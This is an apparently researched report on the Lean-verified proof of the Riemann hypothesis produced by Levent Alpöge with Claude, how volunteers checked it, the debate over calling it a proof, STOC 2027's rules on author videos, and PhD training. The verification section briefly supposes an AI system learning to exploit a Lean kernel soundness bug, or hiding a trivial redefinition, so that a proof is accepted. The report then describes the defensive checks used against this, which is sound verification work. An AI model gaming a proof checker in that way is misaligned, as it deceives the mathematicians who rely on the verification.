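Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, so ζ(s) also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for each prime p. The sum is infinite when s is 1 or less, but the function can be extended smoothly to all complex numbers except 1 in only one way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It is also zero at infinitely many points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these points have real part 1/2.

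Riemann found a formula for the number of primes up to x that starts from a smooth estimate and corrects it with a wave for each non-trivial zero. The wave for a zero with real part β grows in height roughly like x to the power β. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so a zero on one side has a partner on the other. The estimate is therefore most accurate if all the zeros are on the line.

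For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴. If the hypothesis is true, the smooth estimate of that count is wrong by at most a few trillion, so roughly its first ten digits are right. OpenAI's October result still allowed zeros with real parts up to 7/8, so the error could have been on the order of 10²¹, or several per cent of the total.

Riemann thought the hypothesis very likely but did not pursue a proof because his memoir did not need one. In an August 2026 mathematical paper, Claude still described the hypothesis as unproven.

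Alpöge's library also proves the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to ζ and describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. Mathematicians call this the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that they often use the name for wider families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

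### The four-page note

The library came in 14 parts. Volunteers who unpacked it counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, an average of about 21 lines per result. They found no comments explaining what any of it was for.

Alpöge wrote in the note that he and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but that he had decided not to post it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Thomas Bloom remarked that the length surprised him more than the proof. A few days later Alpöge admitted on X that the number was a joke. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (自由時報, 2026) reports that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour and that he apologised. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length was 60,000 pages.

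Even 60,000 pages is about four times the usual estimate for the length of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. At 20 minutes to two hours a page, one person reading full-time would need ten to sixty years. Alpöge bet that most of it would prove unnecessary. His joke could not affect the theorem, since none of the checks relied on the note. But the note was the only account of how the proof worked, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

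In the note, Alpöge traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a different version of the Riemann hypothesis. That version concerns equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1, where x and y come from a number system with p elements. The number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. When p is 5, for example, this equation has 8 solutions, and the limit is 9.

Stepanov's method depends on how strongly a polynomial vanishes at a point. The polynomial (x − 1)³ is zero at 1 and stays very close to zero nearby, so mathematicians count 1 as a root three times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots counted this way, so it can have at most 20 roots that each count five times. Stepanov constructed a polynomial of fairly low degree that vanishes strongly at every solution of the equation, which limits the number of solutions.

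With ordinary whole numbers, it isn't clear what vanishing strongly at a prime would mean. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this vanishing with a chain of theta lifts between unitary groups. A theta lift takes a highly symmetric function that belongs to one group and produces one that belongs to another. The modular forms in Viazovska's sphere packing proof are simple examples of such functions. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of a sum over primes, so a sum with a million terms would need on the order of a thousand lifts.

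The argument also uses many other theories. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A specialist will recognise the theories named in the note but can't tell from it why a chain of lifts forces the zeros onto the line.

Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But he guided the work repeatedly between 6 October and 16 November, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

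### Four questions about a Lean library

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to checking such a release. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it: whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel.

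He had OpenAI's October release in mind. He estimated that of the about 290 papers in it that came with Lean code, 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside the paper could have assumed that it did.

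Buzzard gives an example of how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean writes that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because the statement is false and so nobody could prove it. A mistake is dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

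Checking a formal statement for errors can take a long time. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, presumably because a wrong entry in the list of groups would have made the theorem false.

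The Riemann hypothesis was much easier because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before the proof. It is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign a finite value to ζ(1), which is really infinite. Loeffler and Stoll's project had also used these definitions to prove known theorems, including Dirichlet's theorem that suitable arithmetic progressions contain infinitely many primes. That is good evidence that the definitions mean what they should, and they were written too early to have been adjusted to suit Alpöge's proof.

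The statements about L-functions need to be checked separately because they are part of Alpöge's release, not Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Some L-functions have a column of zeros with real part 0, and the statements exclude these by requiring the real part to be greater than 0. If Alpöge had written "at least 0", two of the statements would have been false.

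Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the library first, followed by Simon DeDeo, and dozens of others then reported the same result. A successful build rules out ordinary errors and missing files but not `sorry` placeholders, so volunteers searched the text for those and for extra axioms, and found neither. They also confirmed that the archive's copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. In case the code was fetching or altering something during the build, one group compiled everything again in a sandbox with no access to the internet or the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same output.

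A redefinition would be easy to hide in 17 million lines. Suppose one file gave the name `riemannZeta` to a function that always equals 1. The final theorem would still look right, but it would be trivially true because that function has no zeros. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's library proves and found them identical. The proof also depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not simply assumed what they needed.

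Lean had recently had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let Lean's kernel accept a proof of something false. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might learn to exploit such a flaw. The kernel mattered more than usual here because some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip Lean's preliminary checks.

Volunteers therefore exported the proof as a plain record of logical steps, which can't run code, and gave it to several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A false proof would have had to get past all of them. A flaw in Lean's logic could still have affected every checker, but two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, based on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem.

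On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to each of Buzzard's first three questions, ruled out a kernel bug and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. A few of the slowest runs, including one that Buzzard was waiting for, were still running the next morning, but no check rejected anything. Sutherland put the chance of an error at "approximately zero", whereas the twelve referees who spent four years checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture were 99 per cent certain that it was correct.

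### True for reasons nobody could give

Mathematicians could use the theorem at once. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer need that assumption. One example is Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log(log n), with natural logarithms. The divisors of 5040 add up to 19,344, just over the limit of about 19,237. Those of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is under the limit of nearly 39,900. Guy Robin proved in the 1980s that the inequality holds for every n above 5040 if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Volunteers derived the inequality by joining an existing formal version of that equivalence to Alpöge's theorem, which they could do without knowing what a theta lift is.

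But, as Buzzard told a reporter, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936 helps to explain what he was missing. It has the same kind of symmetry about a line as ζ, but it is not a product over primes, and some of its zeros are off the line. Any proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore contain a step that works for ζ and fails for that function. A number theorist who understood Alpöge's proof could identify that step and explain why it works. The kernel checks the step along with millions of others, and its output doesn't show that this one matters more.

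Alpöge had announced two other results that day with collaborators. In Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, all three appear in order of how "digested" they were:

- Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a human-readable proof that a fluid without friction can blow up with no outside force.
- Alpöge and Buckmaster had a proof of the same for a fluid with friction. The paper was "technically human-readable" but unfinished. Its strategy was clear, because they had followed a route that experts expected to work. They used a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.
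- The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

The order depends on how much work remains for people who want to learn the method. It has little to do with certainty, since all three came with Lean code. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest the Riemann proof, but noted that they at least had a human author to ask. Alpöge planned to give talks and publish a proper write-up, and expected others to simplify the argument massively. It is unclear how much he can help with the parts he has not mastered himself.

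### Masullo's 940 pages

A second proposed proof appeared on the same day. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had finished a doctorate under Brian Conrad in 2019. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil 2026) describes the draft as "all human, with no AI". Conrad had been reading it for months and giving extensive feedback, and so far it was "looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing anything, but Alpöge's release changed their minds.

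Some mathematicians were relieved to have something to read. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) contrasted a serious attempt of "merely" a thousand pages with inscrutable output from proprietary technology, and added, "I know what I'll be reading."

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. Such reports are not conclusive, because chatbots often object strongly to errors that are easy to fix. A public project then formalised the draft in Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these may be slips, as most of the errors in the classification were. The serious finding was that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

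An argument for the hypothesis is circular if it assumes a statement equivalent to the hypothesis. Someone could "prove" the hypothesis in a few lines by quoting Robin's inequality, but would then have to prove the inequality, which is just as hard. Alpöge's theorem shows that Masullo's step is true, but the step still gives nobody an independent reason to believe the hypothesis.

It would be unfair to judge Masullo by a draft that was a year from its planned release and, by Masullo's own account, far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The episode is more informative about how proofs are checked. Vakil relied on a trusted expert who had read closely for months, which is how mathematicians have nearly always judged long proofs. In this case, readers with AI models learned more in a few hours. Being able to read a proof makes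 its mistakes much easier to find, but does not make them less likely.

### Ten days of rewriting

By the end of November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite Alpöge's proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times shorter than the original, and had added a reading guide. The new version has fewer lines than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. If the 60,000 pages of prose shrank by the same factor, they would come to about a thousand, somewhat fewer than Aschbacher and Smith needed for the quasithin groups. That is still a lot of advanced number theory to read, but the original length evidently had more to do with how Alpöge and Claude had worked than with how hard the theorem is.

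Others worked on explaining the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page exposition, then followed it with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude. Bartosz Naskręcki made an interactive map of the proof that links to individual lines of the Lean code.

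AI systems wrote much of this material, so it is hard to tell how well anyone understands the proof. Someone who writes 265 pages of exposition unaided has nearly always had to think through the argument, but someone who directs three AI systems may not have, and readers can only find out by asking questions. Adriazola makes this easier by stating exactly which steps are taken on trust, so readers know where to start asking. Lei and Ren's simplified proof of the Navier–Stokes result is stronger evidence of understanding, because they changed the argument itself.

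Axiom, the company that formalised the classification, extended the method within ten days to the zeta functions of whole families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalised as part of it. Until recently, people had to understand a method like this before they could extend it, but a company with AI agents can probably now use one to prove a new theorem before anyone on its staff understands it well enough to lecture on it.

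McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks the proof's length is a sign that mathematicians lack the right concepts, and takes any real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If so, someone still has to find the definitions that would make the proof short. The shorter versions should help, because a person can search 300,000 lines for a recurring pattern much more easily than 17 million.

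### Whether to call it a proof

The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants mathematical research to be free from dependence on AI models and the companies that own them, responded on the day of the announcement. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) called the release a "Lean program confirming the Riemann Hypothesis". The statement objected that no human could claim to understand the document or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. It also argued that the hypothesis had been valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the announcement did not advance understanding in the same way.

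The point about certainty has turned out to be the weakest. The next day, volunteers ran checks that didn't rely on Anthropic and gave mathematicians better grounds for confidence than they have for most published theorems. The point about responsibility is stronger. When a referee questioned Wiles about a step in his proof, Wiles could see the gap and knew what the step was supposed to do. Alpöge could not have answered many such questions in November.

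The association also sees milestones like this one as publicity for AI companies. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge had anticipated the suspicion and called the cynical interpretation false.

Chu (2026) argued in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* that mathematicians were in the same position as the day before, quite sure that the hypothesis was true but unable to prove it. Chu was right about the missing explanation but understated the change, because before 20 November a careful author who used the hypothesis had to state it as an assumption. Chu also thought that only extensive peer review could settle the matter, and that mathematicians had no way to reward reviewers.

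The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and question whether the code is a proof at all. They argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. Mathematicians trust one another in practice, but in principle a reader can always check the argument for themselves, because proofs are intelligible and people can share the ideas in them. Formal proofs came to be seen as the ideal because a machine can check them without understanding them, and De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written ones should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal. They had begun to worry about the purpose of mathematics in September, when *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asked whether AI might "solve" the subject as people say it solved chess.

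De Toffoli and Duede's argument is close to the one Thomas Tymoczko made about the four colour theorem in 1979, and it has the same difficulty. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check of Alpöge's proof without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, though they do have to trust the checker. But a number theorist who cites the classification of finite simple groups has to trust about a hundred authors. De Toffoli and Duede's test is also about what a reader could do in principle, and a reader with enough years could follow the Lean code line by line.

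Their insistence on shared ideas is more persuasive. But if a proof must be intelligible, the hypothesis might, oddly, go from unproved to proved as people read Adriazola's 73 pages, even though no step that Lean has checked would change.

Thomas Hales, who spent more than a decade on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, had put the opposite view in October. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) wrote that a formal proof is a mathematical proof that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations. He values consistency and reliability most in mathematics. On that view, Alpöge's library is as good a proof as there could be. The Lean and Mathlib communities also called it a proof without qualification, and then said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check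 available but expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

So hardly anyone on either side thinks the work is finished, and mathematicians can rely on the theorem whichever word they prefer. They disagree more sharply about how an author should behave. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) replied that the alternative was to throw the proof in the trash. He thought Conrad was applying a rule from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it.

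Calegari borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a vast library that already holds every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. Calegari's post ends, "Now the work on RH can begin." A reader complained that the image made Alpöge sound passive, and Calegari agreed, admitting to not knowing how to judge the achievement.

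The Clay Mathematics Institute had to take a position because it had offered a million dollars for a proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from early December, describes the hypothesis as the most classical and compelling of its seven problems. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute considers the announcement historic but is not paying yet. Formal verification alone does not satisfy the institute's rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance.

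These conditions give Alpöge a good reason to finish the write-up and give the talks. But people like Rubinstein and Adriazola could do most of the work needed to meet the conditions and still have no obvious claim to the money.

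## STOC 2027: a conference changes its rules on papers and talks

Authors have to submit a recorded talk with every paper for STOC 2027, a conference in theoretical computer science. The organisers want evidence that at least one author understands the result, because an AI system can now find a proof and write it up for someone who doesn't understand it.

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, will hold its 59th meeting in June 2027 in Atlanta. Mathematicians mostly publish in journals and go to conferences to talk to one another, but theoretical computer scientists use their leading conferences for both. A committee of experts selects the papers, the conference publishes them, and their authors present them there. A STOC paper can therefore help a computer scientist's career as much as a paper in a top journal helps a mathematician's. Lance Fortnow has long wanted conferences to concentrate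 more on bringing people together, which he contrasts with the "journal that meets at a hotel" in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026).

### The new rules

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out what worried the 99-member committee. People can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems, the field or why people cared about them. The committee feared that it would get too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would come from people who did not know STOC's standards, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

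STOC 2027 adopted several rules by a vote, as experiments. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, to limit the total number. Authors must give their names, which STOC had hidden from reviewers since 2023. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and names also make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. The organisers post every submission publicly, partly to discourage people from submitting rushed, unfinished drafts.

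Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but reviewers must still make their own judgements. Allowing reviewers to use AI is easier when submissions are public, because giving a public paper to a chatbot doesn't break confidentiality. In a much smaller trial the year before, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback before the deadline from a tool based on Google's Gemini.

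Finally, at least one author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. This rule would have been hard to combine with anonymity, because reviewers who watched the talk would almost certainly learn who wrote the paper.

Fortnow supported much of this but had some objections. He thought the limit of five might hurt students whose adviser is very active, presumably because the adviser could run out of submissions. He also said that people used to submit preliminary results and extend them before publication, since reviewers were expected not to build on unpublished work. With public submissions, some might hold their results back or extend them quickly with AI.

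The committee wants complete papers, so it would probably accept that drawback. Its position on disclosure was closer to Fortnow's. He wanted every paper to include a statement about AI. The STOC call for papers exempted minor editing from disclosure, but in its explanation the committee suggests an "AI methodology" paragraph for all papers, even those written without AI.

### Twice as many papers

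STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. It had seen submissions rise by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and triple to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

The public list STOC posted in November has 1,665 papers, slightly above the forecast range. Reviewers may have fewer to read, because the list dates from just after the deadline for papers, and any paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn.

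Nobody can tell how many papers would have arrived without the limit. At least one author on the list reached the limit, with five papers in a row. But a limit per person does little about newcomers who each submit one paper, and the committee expected newcomers to be least familiar with its standards. Even if only one committee member read each paper, each member would have about 17 to read. Outside reviewers share the work, but most come from the same field.

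The committee can save some time by rejecting badly written papers without a full review. Authors must explain their main ideas clearly in the first ten to twelve pages, and reviewers don't have to look for them in the rest. OpenAI's Unique Games manuscript might well not have met this requirement, judging by Dana Moshkovitz's first impressions. STOC could not have considered it anyway, because all listed authors must be human and OpenAI named none.

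### What a recorded talk can show

A clear written proof used to be good evidence that its author understood it, since hardly anyone could write one otherwise. A talk still requires a person to explain the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask the speaker to cover why the problem matters, the key ideas, and what made the proof difficult. The speaker must be visible and may not use the video to correct errors in the paper or add missing proofs.

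The instructions allow authors to use AI for nearly all of the preparation, including making slides, organising the talk and editing, as long as a human author presents. Fortnow thought it would be too expensive, for now, to fake a whole video of an author explaining a paper. He also thought reviewers could easily spot a script written by AI.

That second claim seems optimistic, because someone who has rehearsed a good script ten times doesn't sound as if they are reading it. But rehearsing may be partly what the committee wants. An author who has a chatbot ask them questions until they can talk for 25 minutes without notes will have learned quite a lot about the paper, and much more than one who reads the same words from a screen beside the camera, even though the two videos could look alike.

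A few questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. For example, someone who had memorised a talk on Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture might be unable to answer Martin Roetteler's question about the eigenvalues. According to AGMAI, the advisory group on AI and mathematics, researchers have normally given seminars on their important work and answered their colleagues' questions. In the STOC video, they present their work but don't take questions.

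Asking questions live might not take the committee much longer than watching videos. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take between 555 and 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each committee member. Ten minutes of questions for every paper would take about 280 hours, and the committee could limit the questions to papers it was about to accept. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) similarly recommends giving more weight to discussion and oral examinations when judging people. But calls are difficult to arrange across time zones, and people who are nervous or not fluent in English would find them harder than recording a video, which they can redo.

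Fortnow worried that the videos would put non-native speakers at a disadvantage and reinforce unconscious bias. The committee responds that reviewers evaluate the paper, not the video, and that production quality doesn't count. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Yet the instructions also allow them to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", without considering the paper's technical merits. It would be fairer to let reviewers reject a paper because of its talk only when the talk shows that the speaker doesn't understand the paper, since people can understand a proof and still explain it badly.

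Only the reviewers will see the videos, so authors can make a simple recording without worrying about how it looks, but students can't learn from 1,665 explanations of new research. STOC has asked for video talks since 2020, at first because of the pandemic, and the earlier videos were for the public. *The STOC Video* (Huiberts, 2026) gives figures for a video about a STOC 2026 paper. Sophie Huiberts put the video on YouTube after waiting four months for the conference to post most of its recordings.

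People watched the 21.5-minute talk for a total of 41 hours in its first days, equivalent to 114 full viewings. Many stopped early, and Huiberts estimated that about 57 people had watched essentially all of it, which is still a good audience for a technical talk. An older video of hers has reached 137.5 hours of viewing in nearly two years, with only about a quarter of that in the first week. She spends half a week on each video and gets fewer questions than after a talk in person, though people she meets later often tell her they have watched one.

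Moshkovitz's talks on the Unique Games proof show how useful a longer explanation to an audience can be. She found the central construction bewildering on the evening of OpenAI's release. Aaronson reports that she then studied the proof with other specialists, GPT-6 Astra and Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. Within about four weeks, she had given two whiteboard talks on it at the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

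She planned to repeat them in Austin on 4 November as a single two-hour talk, with the first hour on background and the second on the new construction. Half an hour would barely have covered the background. She also wasn't an author of the proof. The STOC rule covers only authors explaining their own papers, but much of the explaining of AI-written proofs will have to come from non-authors like her.

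The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos changed any of them. The organisers of FOCS, the other leading general conference in the field, are considering similar rules. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask whether FOCS should require videos in 2027, and whether these should be public. They also ask whether an incomprehensible paper should be rejected even if its result is strong, and how a conference should handle several rounds of improvements that arrive before it meets. The non-binding survey followed a discussion at a meeting on 9 November and stays open until 4 January.

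### Journals, registries and forums

The journal *Mathematical Discourse* offers authors credit for the talk itself. Kathryn Mann, Akshay Venkatesh and Rachel Webb founded it in 2026 to publish videos of research talks in pure mathematics. According to its *About* page, reviewers judge a talk by its clarity, novelty and mathematical interest. They leave correctness to the author, and the main results must also be available in writing.

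This rewards exposition directly, and the videos are public. The journal is open for submissions, but it is too new to know whether publishing a talk there will help someone get a job. Huiberts complains that the journal doesn't count theoretical computer science as mathematics, so STOC authors will have to take their talks elsewhere. She invites them to submit to the YouTube channel of EATCS, a European association for the field.

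Palomar, a public registry of results checked in Lean, rewards verification. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) explains that an author submits a proof of any length, a description in ordinary language, and a short file that states the theorem in Lean. One program checks that the proof establishes exactly the stated theorem. An AI model then judges whether the description appears to match the formal statement.

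The second check is meant to catch mismatches like those Kevin Buzzard found in OpenAI's October release, but the model could still make a mistake. Neither check tests whether a written proof matches the formal one, which was the problem with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal.

Tao registered the first entry, a formal proof of Sendov's conjecture about the roots of polynomials, on 13 August. An entry at Palomar from 4 December is number 89. If entries are numbered in order, people have registered five or six a week. The total is small compared with the 300 manuscripts with formal proofs that OpenAI released in one day.

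Marco Trombetti, of the University of Naples, thinks formal checking leaves out too much. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) introduces a site where people can post AI-generated proofs for others to correct, simplify and explain. Trombetti wants to record separately who generated a proof, who verified it and who turned it into readable mathematics. If a mathematician reduces fifty pages from an AI system to five that others can learn from, the site should show that contribution. People could also check what AI systems have already tried before paying for another attempt.

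In principle this rewards verification, exposition and some digestion. Trombetti supplied some of the first material, AI-written papers on open problems in group theory, without having checked every detail. That is a reasonable way to test the site, but it leaves the checking to other people when [expert time is already short](). Credit on the site will be worth little unless employers take notice of it.

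Two other projects respond specifically to OpenAI's October release. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites everyone from students to professors to improve the manuscripts and their citations, and asks for volunteers to review the changes. This is useful expository work that a student can do without proving a new theorem.

The other is a forum that seven mathematicians launched in November because they found the collection intimidating and did not always know whom to ask. MathHelm (2026) asks researchers to register under their real names and comment on whatever they have read. They may explain one step, ask a question or upload notes. The founders insist that nobody is obliged to check AI-generated papers.

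Of all these projects, MathHelm is the most like the comments under Aaronson's post about Huang's proof, so it comes closest to helping people digest proofs. Its users get little reward beyond having their names on helpful remarks, but people improved Huang's proof in 2019 for no more than that. They were all discussing one short proof, though, while MathHelm's users could be spread over more than 700 manuscripts and might find nobody else reading the same one.

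The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October wanted universities to reward more of this work, and recommended that academic incentives change as different kinds of work become more or less valuable. In their Harvard CMSA report, they also asked for publication formats that can include databases and interactive work as well as exposition. They wanted formal proofs to supplement existing practice, and experts in each subject to guide the building of shared libraries.

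These recommendations cover verification and exposition, and credit for large collaborations could also support digestion. But the recommendations are not binding, and universities have had little more than a month to consider them. The participants suggested that a future summit might take up publication, but they thought mathematics departments could act sooner on how they review and hire people.

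## Doctoral training and hiring after the 2026 results

A doctoral student in mathematics typically spends four or five years proving something new under a supervisor's guidance. Many thesis problems extend someone else's recent result, so the student learns a subject and one more person understands that result well. In 2026 AI systems began to solve some such problems in minutes. Supervisors now have to decide what to give students instead, and hiring committees can learn less about candidates from their papers.

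### What a thesis problem does

Suppose a supervisor asks a student to extend Hao Huang's theorem about the n-dimensional cube, whose corners are strings of n bits. Half of the corners can be chosen so that no two are neighbours, but any larger set contains a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. The student has to find out whether this is still true when each place in the string can be 0, 1 or 2.

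The student would probably try Huang's proof first. It relies on the fact that the two routes between opposite corners of a square cancel. With three values, a single position can also change from 0 to 2 to 1, and no other two-step route cancels this one.

The student might then try a small case. When n is 2, the strings form a 3 × 3 board, and squares in the same row or column are neighbours. The student can choose at most three squares with no two of them neighbours. If the theorem still held, any four squares would include one with at least √2 chosen neighbours, which means at least two. But if the student picks the first two squares of the top row and the last square of each of the other rows, each chosen square has only one chosen neighbour, so the theorem fails.

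This might take an afternoon rather than the years a thesis problem takes, but the benefits are similar. The student learns which step of Huang's proof depends on there being only two values, and can warn anyone who hopes to use the proof elsewhere. Fields can shrink without newcomers like this student, and Thurston believed this had happened to foliations.

A student can learn from a first problem that isn't deep. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October. One respondent wrote a first paper because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations for a more general case of an earlier paper. The respondent thinks AI could easily do those calculations now, but learned a lot from the project, and the older student became a mentor for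 the rest of the PhD.

Proving a new theorem helped a student find a job. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, point out that careers and PhD programmes developed around rewarding rare proofs of hard results. Finding such a proof usually took years of learning, so employers could treat it as evidence of that learning.

### When a model gets there first

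At the end of July, Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford saw for herself that AI could solve major mathematical problems. Over the next month or two, a single prompt became enough to solve some difficult problems, including some she had failed to solve. By September, Goldberg thought it "very difficult, and probably impossible" to identify suitable problems for PhD students, because the next month's model could probably do in minutes whatever a student could do in four years of hard thought.

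Some of Brandenberger and colleagues' respondents had already experienced this. One belonged to a research group that had agreed to work on its problems with little help from AI. The group described its unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another had seen AI results overtake collaborators' papers after announcements about two well-known problems. One problem was in group theory and the other was in percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in random networks.

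Students can also lose a project even if nobody has solved the problem. One respondent had decided against at least two projects because they feared spending two months on a problem that a model might then solve immediately. Their current project had been stuck for several weeks because of a closely related paper written entirely by AI. The respondent couldn't work out what its main theorem stated, and none of the paper's human authors could clarify much.

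*Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which objects to a Caltech event where participants prompt AI models to solve open problems, points out that mathematicians take care not to scoop colleagues who have nearly finished. That courtesy depends on people knowing who is working on what. But some survey respondents have become reluctant to share unfinished work, and one wrote that nobody can safely mention open problems or future directions in a paper any more. Supervisors often look for thesis problems in those passages, so good problems may become harder to find even if no model has solved them.

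Other respondents had benefited from AI. One could now get a question about a paper answered without waiting to meet an adviser. Another got stuck less often, but had missed some obvious observations because it is hard to look for a sixth idea when AI has already offered five.

The Straits Times reports that experts expect the upheaval to affect graduate students most. One reason is that established researchers can recover more easily when a model proves a result before they do. Dana Moshkovitz, for example, knew enough about the Unique Games Conjecture to give talks on OpenAI's proof within weeks. A second-year student would have lost the main result of their thesis and probably couldn't have explained the new proof.

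### How many students are leaving

*AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports a survey in which 69.9 per cent of respondents said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. In the same survey, 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic post. Nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 372 results on 6 October, so opinions may have changed since.

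These figures show what respondents expect to do, not how many have left. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90 per cent to 85 counts the same as one who has decided to leave. The survey also spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, mostly in the United States, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check.

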